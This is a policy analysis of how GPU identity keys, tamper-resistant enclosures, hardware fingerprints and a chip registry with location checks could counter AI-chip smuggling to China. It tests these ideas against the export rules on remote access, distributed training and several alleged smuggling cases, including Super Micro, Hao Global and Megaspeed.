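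*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a 5G radio and its cryptographic hardware in the same package as the GPU, so that the chip could answer timed challenges through a private mobile-phone cell at the data centre. If the radio and the key were further apart, a smuggler could lengthen the link between them and move the GPU away. But the design assumes that nobody can tamper with the package, so it doesn't solve the problem of an extracted key.

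### Enclosures that reveal or react to tampering

A maker can also surround the chip with an enclosure that makes it harder to reach the key unnoticed. Petrie and Aarne compare several designs:

| Enclosure | When someone opens it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | it keeps visible marks | an inspector has to see them |
| Tamper-responsive | sensors trigger the erasure of the key or disable the chip | the sensors need power at all times |
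| Key-forming | its electrical properties change, so the chip can no longer recreate its key | measuring them may take seconds, too slow for some attacks |

Tamper-evident enclosures are the simplest to build, and some of the techniques come from monitoring nuclear material. Petrie and Aarne concede that people could apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they think it would be hard to tamper with a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing.

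Visible marks are of limited help in tracing smuggled chips. If a GPU has been smuggled from Johor to Shenzhen, no American inspector will see its marks, and the empty slot in Johor is already enough to start an investigation. Marks are more useful when someone has copied a GPU's key but the GPU hasn't left yet, or when BIS has asked the owner to send the GPU in. Avellar and Grunewald propose training embassy staff to look for replicas and for identifiers moved from one chip to another.

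An enclosure that destroys the key is better suited to a passport system, because the smuggler then has no key to leave behind in Johor. Its sensors would need a battery during shipping and storage, whereas an enclosure that forms the key doesn't need one. According to Petrie and Aarne, four devices had the highest rating under the US government's validation scheme for cryptographic hardware, and nobody had publicly broken any of them, although an older IBM model had been broken.

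Those devices produce far less heat than an AI chip. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so its enclosure has to let air or liquid carry the heat away without giving an intruder a way in. Enclosing a whole server or rack makes cooling easier but repairs harder. If GPUs fail independently at 5 percent a year, the rate CNAS assumed, an enclosure with eight GPUs has a 34 percent chance of at least one failure in a year, and one with 72 has about a 98 percent chance. The operator would have to open the enclosure for repairs or install spare GPUs from the start.

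False alarms must also be very rare. If one enclosure in 1,000 reacted by mistake each year, an owner of 100,000 individually enclosed GPUs would lose 100 keys a year, or 100 GPUs if the enclosures disabled them. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would tolerate security hardware that raised costs by 1 or 2 percent, or by 5 percent if regulations required it.

### One key in two places

Landmarks can detect a copied key if the devices holding the copy and the original both answer. If landmarks in Singapore and Frankfurt, about 10,000 kilometres apart, each received an answer using the same key within 10 milliseconds during the same minute, each answer came from within 1,500 kilometres of its landmark, so two devices must have the key.

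The registry could also detect copies that are close together by giving the chip a new random number at the end of each check and requiring that number at the next one. If a copy answered first and received the new number, the original would give the old number at its next check and fail. The failure would show that two devices shared the key, but not which was the original. The chip's firmware would need to store the number securely.

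These tests work only if both devices contact the registry. A careful smuggler would let the computer in Johor respond and prevent the GPU in Shenzhen from doing so, so the registry would have no second response to compare.

The buyer in Shenzhen might still reveal the duplicate by renting the GPU to customers who ask Nvidia's service to confirm that it is genuine. Nvidia would then see the same identifier that was in use in Johor. To detect the duplicate, Nvidia would have to compare these requests with the registry, which some customers would regard as surveillance. The buyer could avoid the comparison by offering only computing without attestation.

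Duplicate serial numbers are easier to find because they appear in paperwork. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a central registry would let BIS cross-check reports from different companies and notice patterns of diversion. If a data centre in Johor and a reseller in Thailand both listed a GPU with the same serial number, BIS could ask each to have its GPU sign a challenge in front of an inspector.

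### Revocation and its cost to honest owners

Once Nvidia knows that somebody has copied a GPU's key, it can revoke the key's certificate. If a computer in Johor was using the copied key to pass as a GPU in Shenzhen, it can no longer do so, though the GPU itself keeps working. The registry then lists the GPU as unaccounted for, and its registered owner has to produce it.

An honest owner may have the same problem. Suppose a repair company copies a GPU's key and returns the GPU, and the data centre later sells it to a hospital. If Nvidia revokes the certificate, the hospital's GPU will fail attestation, and software that requires a valid result won't send the GPU data. The hospital then can't use the GPU for confidential work and will struggle to resell it.

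The harm is much greater after a leak at the factory. If the thief took 90,000 keys and 2 percent of those GPUs were diverted, revoking all of the certificates would affect 1,800 diverted GPUs and 88,200 lawful ones. If Nvidia left the certificates valid, it would be accepting answers the thief could forge. It could put them on hold while inspectors visited the riskiest sites, but the lawful owners would need another way to prove which GPUs they had. A second key created by the operator when the chip arrived, as in the Caliptra design, would help because the factory would never have had it.

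Automatic penalties can harm honest owners even when nobody has stolen a key. Rajaraman and colleagues set a time limit that about one honest answer in 1,000 would miss. They then replayed simulated checks under a rule that erased a chip's key after one late answer. Within 1,000 checks, the rule disabled 11 of 20 honest chips on their fast radio link and 9 of 20 on an ordinary 5G link. The trial was small, but the result is close to what arithmetic predicts, since the chance of at least one late answer in 1,000 checks is:

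1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

They would instead give the chip a short lease after each successful check and let it resume work as soon as it passed again. In the replay, no honest chip stopped for more than one check. The verifier would flag a chip for investigation only after nine late answers in its last 1,000. Nvidia could likewise revoke a certificate only after an investigation, because one strange answer is weak evidence that someone has copied a key.

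### Recovery through new firmware

Nvidia can recover from some key leaks with a firmware update. New firmware gives an H100 a new attestation key, which a thief who had learned only the old key couldn't calculate.

If a flaw exposed attestation keys, Nvidia could release corrected firmware and then refuse answers signed with the old keys. The registry would still identify each GPU by its permanent identity key. The GPU must also reject the old firmware, or a thief could reinstall it and exploit the flaw again. Petrie and Aarne describe this rollback protection as a check that the firmware's version number is higher than a number in the chip's secure memory.

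Nvidia would have to set a deadline for the update. A short deadline would penalise data centres that test new firmware for weeks before they install it, and a long one would give the thief more time to use the stolen keys. Owners of isolated networks would have to carry the update in by hand.

This repair fails if the thief has the permanent identity key, because the thief can then sign a certificate for any attestation key. Nvidia can't change a key that it has burned into fuses. It would have to revoke the GPU's identity, and the owner would need a replacement or some other way to identify the GPU.

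### Fingerprints instead of keys

A hardware fingerprint could identify a chip without a stored key that can be stolen, because it relies on small manufacturing differences between GPUs. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) showed that a website could use these differences to tell apart computers with identical hardware and software, by timing how quickly the different parts of a GPU completed small drawing tasks. The researchers collected almost 371,000 fingerprints from more than 2,500 volunteers' devices. Adding their method to an existing tracking program increased the median time the program could follow a device by up to 67 percent. The timings were noisy, so the same GPU never gave exactly the same result twice.

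Tee and Happel adapted the idea for export control. Before a GPU is sold, the maker runs a test program on it with many random seeds, which are numbers that set the details of the test, and records the fingerprint for each. The verifier later sends one of these seeds as a challenge and compares the new fingerprint with the recorded one. It uses each seed only once, like any other challenge.

In the test, different parts of the GPU race to add one to a shared counter, and each records the number it reads there. Small hardware differences affect which part gets there first. The seed determines which threads take part and how long each waits, and the program repeats the race many times.

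To compare two fingerprints, Tee and Happel add up the differences between corresponding numbers. Suppose the maker recorded (4, 7, 2) for one GPU and (6, 3, 5) for another, and a GPU now returns (4, 6, 2). Its distance from the first record is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, and from the second it is 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, so this is probably the first GPU.

The test was run ten times with each of two seeds on each of 24 rented H200s, for 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the maker's records and the other two as later checks. The results are averages over the possible ways to divide the runs.

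| Check | Correct GPU identified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

A random guess among 24 GPUs would be right about 4 percent of the time, so the fingerprints contain information about the individual chip. In a separate test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds also produced clearly different fingerprints.

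The test had only 24 GPUs, while a registry would have millions. Even the perfect score is compatible with an error rate of 1.5 percent, which would mean 1,500 mistakes in one round of checks on 100,000 GPUs. Tee and Happel expect a larger population to require more fingerprints from each chip. The registry's task would also differ slightly from the one they tested. It would know which GPU was supposed to answer and would have to decide whether the match was close enough, but fingerprints from the same GPU occasionally varied a lot.

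At 2.9 seconds a run and eight runs per seed, enrolling enough seeds at the factory for monthly checks over five years would take about 23 minutes per GPU. Enrolling enough for daily checks over the same period would take nearly 12 hours.

Nobody has yet shown that the fingerprints are stable. Tee and Happel list the effects of ageing, transport, restarts and temperature changes as open questions. These gaps are serious because every exported GPU travels from the factory to a data centre and then runs hot for years. If its fingerprint drifted, an honest owner would appear to have swapped the GPU. Tee and Happel suggest recording fingerprints under a range of conditions or correcting for predictable changes, but either would make enrolment more work.

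It is also unknown whether someone could imitate a fingerprint. The method is secure only if nobody can produce the right answer in time without the GPU. Before selling a GPU, a smuggler could run the test on it about 30,000 times a day and try to use the results to build a model that predicts its answers to new seeds. Tee and Happel call for repeated attempts to break the method and suggest developing many tests, so that an owner can't prepare for all of them.

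A weaker fingerprint identifies only the GPU's model. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small rounding differences in a GPU's calculations, which vary between models but not between chips of the same model. This test could show that an ordinary computer was answering with a stolen H200 key, but it would accept any other H200. If the registry tested 2,400 GPUs at the same moment, a smuggler who had sent them to China might need 2,400 others of the same model to answer in time, which would defeat the purpose of sending the originals.

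As Rajaraman and colleagues point out, fingerprinting shows which chip is responding but not where it is. Tee and Happel want to estimate the chip's location by timing how long its fingerprint takes to come back, but small variations in the test's running time could hide a move from Johor to Shenzhen. For now, fingerprints would be more useful during inspections. An inspector who connects directly to a GPU in Johor already knows where it is, and can test it with an unused seed to check whether it is the chip the maker enrolled, even if someone has copied its key.

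## What does a genuine identity leave unproven?

Suppose nobody has copied any keys, and a GPU in Johor answers every challenge promptly from its registered site. BIS then knows which GPU it is and that it isn't in China, but not who controls the company that owns the GPU or who is using it. BIS also learns nothing about chips that have no registry entry.

### The owner behind the registered owner

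A company's legal owners are the people or companies listed as its shareholders. Its beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, perhaps through a chain of other companies or through a nominee, who holds shares in their own name for somebody else. A front company conceals the person or parent company it works for.

Suppose a firm in Shenzhen owns 60 percent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 percent of a company in Johor. The Shenzhen firm controls both companies, because it has most of the votes in the holding company, which has most of the votes in the Johor company. Yet its share of the Johor company is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent, which looks like a minority stake. If a nominee held the Shenzhen firm's shares in the holding company, the public records might show no Chinese owner.

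The GPU's signature would be the same no matter who owned the buyer's shares. Nvidia could add the owner's name to the certificate, but it would only be repeating what the buyer had told it.

Even a manufacturer that knows which chips it has made can be wrong about who is buying them. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. TSMC made those chips itself, so it had no reason to doubt they were genuine.

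BIS therefore relies on exporters and data centres to investigate ownership. Its November 2026 rule on remote access requires them to check both a customer's ultimate parent and "any direct or indirect ownership or control" from China and the other listed countries, as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) points out. A Singapore company with a Singapore parent and a 10 percent Chinese shareholder may not need a licence, but the records should still include that shareholder. If a data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before going ahead, according to National Law Review.

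A registry could let BIS compare buyers, which might show that fifty companies with different names share a director, an address or a bank account. This wouldn't prove that they were fronts, since many honest companies use the same accountant's address, but BIS would know whose bank records to request.

### Chinese customers of foreign data centres

An honest owner may also rent the GPU to someone else. Critics cited by CSIS note that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

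Before November 2026, such rentals to Chinese companies appeared lawful. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS now maintains the rules have forbidden the practice since 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about earlier deployments contestable.

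The rule for new rentals is clearer. Under BIS rules, a data centre needs a licence to serve such customers above a limit of 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it 15,840 units, so the 758th H200 takes a data centre over the limit. The table assumes a site in Malaysia with no other customers from the listed countries.

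| Customer | Licence needed for the remote access? |
|---|---|
| Beijing company renting 500 H200s | no |
| Beijing company renting 1,000 H200s | yes |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company renting 1,000 | yes |
| Singapore cloud company renting 1,000 for a Beijing company's use | yes |
| Beijing company renting 1,000 only for a qualifying commercial recommender system | no, but BIS requires a filing |

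A recommender system suggests products or posts to users. Other rules, such as sanctions, may still forbid a smaller rental. Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

To apply the limit, a data centre has to know each customer's ultimate parent and how many GPUs the customer is using. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that cloud providers already meter usage for billing, but a bill names only the account holder. Suppose three Singapore companies rent 400, 300 and 200 H200s at one site. Each is below the limit, but if they all have the same parent in Beijing, that parent is using 900. If one of the three is a cloud company, it would also have to disclose its customers to a data centre that may be competing for those customers.

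Identity keys could make a data centre's records of who used its GPUs harder to falsify. If the data centre logged each GPU's key hash with the account and the hours of use, an auditor could confirm that the GPUs exist and that none appears under two customers at once. The data centre could still record the wrong customer for a GPU.

A customer can also divide its work among several data centres. The rule adds up the capacity of "linked" sites that share workloads, but BIS first has to discover the link. Members of Tang and Tran's working group thought that if a customer could split a sensitive job across about ten clusters, monitoring thresholds might have to be a tenth as high. A tenth of the BIS limit would be about 75 H200s. Providers might also have to compare payment details, access times and patterns of use across accounts, which would mean collecting much more data about lawful customers.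 Some members replied that well-chosen thresholds would affect mainly large, expensive clusters.

The exemption for recommender systems depends on what the GPUs are computing, which is even harder to establish. A GPU's signed report covers its firmware and settings but not the customer's program, and confidential computing prevents the provider from reading the customer's data. BIS would need workload records from the customer or from monitoring software that the customer would have to accept.

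Nvidia tried a simpler limit in November 2026, when it told data centre operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. If Nvidia measured this in GPUs, an operator with 10,000 H200s could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies, more than six times what BIS allows without a licence.

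### How much hardware would have no entry

Chips sold before enrolment begins would be the largest gap in the registry. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which suggests a total of around 24 million by mid-2026. This total is rough because most of the sales estimates behind it have 90 percent intervals that span a factor of about two, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

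Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided half of total AI chip capacity by mid-2026, according to a Russian summary of Epoch's data, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). IFP estimated that Hopper chips provided just over half as much as Blackwell around the end of 2025. Blackwell's capacity has grown since, so Hopper's share is probably a quarter at most. At least another quarter, or about 6 million H100-equivalents, therefore comes from A100s, Google's TPUs, Huawei's processors and other chips that may not have a signed identity an outsider can check.

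Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so BIS could cover most of the old stock by asking five companies. If their share has held, everyone else owns about 7 million H100-equivalents. That is more than ten times Epoch's estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

Some of these chips are in China legally. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for Chinese buyers and sold them there until the United States banned each one.

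The old stock would quickly become a small part of the total if sales kept growing. The next table assumes that capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, all old chips stay in use, and nobody enrols them later.

| Years after enrolment begins | Unregistered share if all new capacity is enrolled | Unregistered share if 80% of new capacity is enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 51% |
| 2 | 15% | 32% |
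| 3 | 6% | 25% |

If a fifth of new capacity stays outside the registry, the unregistered share can never fall below 20 percent. The amount of old hardware falls much more slowly than its share of total capacity. If 5 percent of the old chips failed each year, about 21 million of the original 24 million H100-equivalents would still be running after three years. IFP found that earlier generations of chips were used to train the most advanced models for about four years.

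These gaps matter less for tracing smuggled chips than for limiting who can train a large model. Google was the only direct buyer of its TPUs until 2026, so few of them would have reached resellers. Huawei's chips don't have to be smuggled into China, and BIS can't make Huawei register them. Tang and Tran's figures imply that in 2026 Chinese factories would make fewer than 500,000 chips comparable to the H200. A regulator that wanted to limit AI training would have to count those chips, even though an export agency can ignore them.

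### Training a model across many small sites

A developer could also keep every site too small to need registration and train one model across all of them. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated this for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The simulated developer has up to two years to train the model. Each site has an ordinary 100-megabit internet connection and at most 16 H100-equivalents, the strictest registration threshold Rahman found in the literature.

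Normally, the GPUs training a model exchange data constantly over very fast links. In the method Rahman modelled, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites share their changes. Suppose a model had a single adjustable number, set to 10. One site changes it to 8 and another to 7. The average of their changes, −2 and −3, is −2.5, so both sites continue from 7.5. A slow connection is enough because the sites compress their changes and share them only occasionally.

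| Target (operations) | Sites | GPUs | Hardware cost | Equivalent well-designed run in one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 32 H100s | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 544 GH200s | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 625 | 31,250 A100s | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The last column is lower for the larger runs because each site has too little memory for a model of the best size. The developer has to train a smaller model on more data, which uses computing power less efficiently. Rahman concludes that distributed training could match current frontier models, but the largest run in the table would be worth only about a third of the computing power Epoch estimates for GPT-5.

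The results are more reliable for the smaller runs because Rahman calibrated the simulation mainly on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about half the smallest target in the table. Rahman also assumed that the developer had enough fresh training data and could keep the sites hidden for two years.

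A registry would make this kind of evasion harder because the developer needs extra chips to make up for the computing power wasted by splitting the work. In the 34-site case, the GPUs perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to do the work of 10²⁵ in a single cluster. If most chips had to pass location checks, a regulator could find the sites, and Rahman expects that the regulator would notice if a large number of chips stopped responding. That seems plausible for 31,250 GPUs but not for 544, which would be hard to distinguish from the lawful chips that are offline on any given day. Rahman rates a registry with location checks as highly effective against private developers and moderately effective against states.

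Older hardware weakens the registry because makers can't add location checks to many chips already in use, and distributed training can combine different kinds of chip. Suppose training above 10²⁴ operations is illegal, and a company's registered GPUs perform 8 × 10²³. If the company adds 80 unregistered A100s and runs them for a year at 40 percent of peak speed, they contribute about 3 × 10²³ more. Even after some loss from splitting the work, the company could exceed the limit while its registered GPUs appeared to comply.

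The A100, which has at best a limited signed identity, is often the best chip for an illegal training run split among unregistered sites. Rahman prices it at $7,000, compared with $25,000 for an H100. Fifty A100s have about the same computing power as 16 H100s but 4,000 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,280, so each site can hold a larger model. Rahman therefore recommends also requiring any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes to register. This would raise the cost of an illegal run of 10²⁵ operations by roughly half and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. The developer would then need more staff, any of whom might report the operation.

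### A smaller search and a costlier front

Supporters of registries and location checks can accept most of these limits because they don't expect a valid answer to prove that a company is obeying the law. Tang and Tran's working group valued location checks for narrowing the search, rather than as a foolproof safeguard. Supporters of the Chip Security Act similarly told CSIS's readers that the checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling through shell companies more expensive.

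This is a good reply in cases of physical smuggling. Without a registry, a front company can take delivery of 2,400 GPUs, send them to Shenzhen and order more under the same name. If there were a registry, the company would have to keep the GPUs at a real site or explain why they had stopped reporting, and it might have to set up a new company for each order.

The reply is much weaker for remote access, because a front company that rents out its GPUs can leave them where they are and pass every check. Making smuggling more expensive could even lead more Chinese companies to rent. Tang and Tran warn that tighter limits on rentals can also increase demand for smuggled chips. BIS would therefore have to enforce both sets of rules, using customer records for rentals and chip identities for smuggling.

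## Would it have caught the known smuggling cases?

Court papers describe some smuggling schemes in enough detail to work out how a passport system would have dealt with them. Suppose Nvidia had enrolled every GPU at the factory and each buyer had to name a site for its GPUs. The GPUs would have had to answer a challenge from that site within 60 days of delivery and every month afterwards, and Nvidia and BIS would both have received a list of missed deadlines. No such rules existed at the time, and smugglers who knew of such rules would have changed their methods.

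The broker Ting-Wei Sun, the businessman Alan Hao Hsu, and Hsu's company have pleaded guilty. The claims against everyone else in these cases are allegations.

### Replica servers in a rented warehouse

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Sun and two Super Micro managers, co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang of the Taiwan office, with conspiring to divert the company's servers to China. According to the charges summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them on. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

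Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea doesn't establish what Liaw and Chang did. Liaw pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on 2 November, while Chang remained a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the three men deceived it.

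The servers held H100, H200 and B200 GPUs, all of which have identity keys. Under the assumed rules, the $510 million batch would have missed its first deadline by mid-July 2025. If an eight-GPU server cost $300,000, which is a guess, the batch contained 1,700 servers and 13,600 GPUs. One GPU failing to respond is weak evidence of diversion, but it would be much harder to explain why 13,600 GPUs with the same owner had never responded.

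The best innocent explanation would be that the data centre was still waiting for power. At about 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling, the batch would have needed some 20 megawatts, and BIS could have checked whether the buyer had leased that much. It would have had to ask the landlord directly, because the indictment alleges that Chang helped produce false leases to make the buyer's data-centre space look sufficient, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

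In reality, auditors and officials went to see the servers in person. Prosecutors allege that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas, some of them for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. They allegedly reused some of these for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove serial number stickers and put them on the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them.

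An inspector who counts boxes can check the number of servers, their appearance and their labels, all of which a smuggler can fake. A replica can't sign a challenge because it has no working GPU, and so no identity key. An inspector could have exposed these replicas by trying to switch one on, but checking signatures against the registry would also expose working decoys. For example, if a smuggler put the sticker from a diverted H200 on another H200, the substitute would give a valid signature, but its key would match a different entry in the registry.

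A few tests would have been enough. Suppose the buyer had kept 100 of the 1,700 servers to show inspectors. The chance that two servers chosen at random were both genuine would be:

100/1,700 × 99/1,699 ≈ 0.3%

A warehouse may not have enough power to run an eight-GPU server, but inspectors could seal two or three servers and take them to a data centre.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious without any such system. As the orders grew, they put shipments on hold and began audits. According to Nonpro Archive, the indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang got the holds removed and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. If the list of missed deadlines had gone only to Super Micro, the same two men might have suppressed it, but they had no such authority over BIS or Nvidia.

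The assumed rules would still have let a lot of hardware through. If the buyer had spent its $2.5 billion evenly over two years, it would have received about $200 million of servers before the first deadline. The $510 million batch moved in about three weeks, so a smuggler could fit a very large order into one 60-day period. Sellers could prevent this by limiting how many GPUs a buyer may have awaiting their first check and delivering more only as earlier ones complete it.

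Smugglers might respond by installing the servers, passing the first check and then shipping them. They would have to do this at a real data centre, and BIS would know within about a month that the GPUs had stopped responding, but not who had received them. Tom's Hardware reports that the servers went through a Thai company to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

### GPUs relabelled as adapters

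Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. He and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They falsified shipping papers, and more than $50 million of their funding came from China.

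The evidence of relabelling comes from the complaints against Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. The Justice Department's account of Hsu's plea doesn't mention it. In *Criminal Complaint*, a sworn statement in Gong's case, BIS agent O'Neill (2025) reports that an undercover agent visited a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May 2025 and saw two workers covering or replacing Nvidia's labels with ones for "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. One worker told the undercover agent that this was for "export purposes". The next day the boxes had new serial numbers and QR codes, and labels describing the contents as an "Adapter Group".

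This is strong evidence that somebody relabelled the GPUs, though a court would have to decide whether Gong was responsible. The complaints also connect the relabelling to a Houston company that matches the description of Hao Global, because that company's GPUs had passed through the same logistics firm.

New labels would defeat a registry that relied on printed serial numbers. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), from Yuan's case, lists 23 seized Nvidia baseboards, which each hold several GPUs. The agents couldn't determine the baseboards' model because the labels had been altered. If the boards held H100s or H200s, BIS could have connected them to a server, sent each GPU a cryptographic challenge and found its registry entry.

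The agents also seized 91 baseboards with eight H200s each, 728 GPUs in all, but found only one invoice and two bills of lading in the warehouse. The invoice named an Australian company as the buyer of 100 H200s. A registry would have shown the last recorded owner of every H200 in the warehouse, and whether any of them should have been in Australia.

A registry would also have made it harder to invent a false sales history. Fox alleges that Yuan and his associates discussed presenting his Virginia company as the customer for the seized goods. In their planning document, they considered two possible sellers, one of which they called a shell company, and noted that contracts and invoices for the chosen version still had to be filled in. If BIS had received a hash of the registry every evening, it could have detected a purchase dated March that was added in June.

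Stopping the GPUs before they left the country would have been harder. Hsu's company bought them inside the United States, where the sale needed no export licence, so a registry limited to exported chips, like the one CNAS proposed in 2023, would not have listed them. A registry would have had to cover domestic sales too.

Even then, a 60-day deadline is slow. The Houston company scheduled one batch for collection on 14 March 2025. The GPUs in it would have missed their deadline on 13 May, the day BIS removed the pallets from the New Jersey warehouse after a tip. By then the network had probably exported other GPUs. Agents found papers from mid-March for 23 "Sandkyan" items addressed to a Hong Kong logistics company.

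Earlier purchases would have given more warning. GPUs delivered in October 2024 would have been overdue by December. In January 2025, according to The Wire China, a company called Fortune Global wired Hsu's firm $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards. If Lenovo could have checked the registry before taking the deposit, it might have found that Hao Global's earlier GPUs had never responded. A buyer using a new company name would have passed that check, so the transfer from Fortune Global could have been the better clue.

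Agents in this case also seized a separate shipment of 85 A100s, older GPUs that have at best a limited signed identity. A cooperating witness had removed their Nvidia labels on the network's instructions and given them to the agents. BIS could still have used its own server and driver to read the numbers that the A100s report electronically, but a remote verifier couldn't have trusted those numbers.

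The network also had money to spend on getting around checks. One alleged member thought the undercover agent had stolen the New Jersey goods and arranged a $1 million payment to get them back. The $2 million assumed earlier for developing a way to copy keys comes to about $2,700 for each of the 728 H200s, not counting the laboratory work on each one.

### Megaspeed's unopened boxes

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, split from the Chinese gaming firm 7Road in 2023 and spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. The United States put it on the Entity List in November 2026 over alleged diversion to China. Megaspeed denies trafficking in chips or renting computing power to Chinese organisations. It says American and Malaysian authorities and Nvidia have all inspected it repeatedly,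 according to ServerNews' Russian report *Bridge Data Centres выгнала из своих ЦОД сингапурское ИИ-неооблако Megaspeed*.

A BIS official visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre in September 2024 and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes. *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of New York Times reporting, describes the visit. American officials feared that Megaspeed might ship the equipment elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence. They passed their concerns to Nvidia and to the Singaporean and Malaysian authorities.

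Nvidia made its own spot checks in 2025. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's efforts to inspect shipments. He said Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", The Korea Times reported. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any, and said the company had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating.

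Under the assumed rules, the boxed GPUs would have had to respond by about the end of November 2024. If they did, and kept responding from Malaysia, Megaspeed would have had much better evidence of its innocence than a series of visits. If they didn't, Megaspeed would have had to let inspectors choose boxes from the registry and open them, or face a penalty.

But an earlier alarm might not have led to earlier action. BIS had suspicions in September 2024 and took 26 months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. It is also unclear who at Nvidia would have handled an alarm. Lawmakers said Jensen Huang had portrayed Teter as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it. Jensen Huang also admitted he had not told Nvidia's board or the government about a personal relationship with Alice Huang, a former top executive of Megaspeed. If only Nvidia had been notified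 of the missed deadlines, its chief executive would have had an undisclosed conflict of interest over one of its largest Asian customers.

Megaspeed's landlords have since begun to remove it. Bridge Data Centres gave the 68.4 megawatts it had reserved for Megaspeed in Malaysia to another company, and DayOne is ending a contract for 18 more, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. At 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, the DayOne contract alone could have powered 12,000 GPUs. A forced move gives a tenant a lawful reason to take thousands of GPUs offline and ship them out. The registry could make diversion harder during the move by requiring Megaspeed to declare the new site first and DayOne to confirm which GPUs had left.

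Indonesian police reportedly raided Megaspeed's local unit in early 2026 and found unused racks but no Nvidia GPUs. The finding proves little without a list of the GPUs that should have been there, because Megaspeed may never have installed any at that site.

A registry would have been more useful for a server rack in Shanghai. Bloomberg found the rack's serial number in Chinese loan documents, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The rack was a GB300 NVL72, which has 72 Blackwell GPUs and can't legally be shipped to China without an American licence. A public warranty database showed that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built it, but Gigabyte wouldn't tell Bloomberg who had bought it. Bloomberg didn't establish how the rack got to Shanghai or whether Megaspeed had ever owned it.

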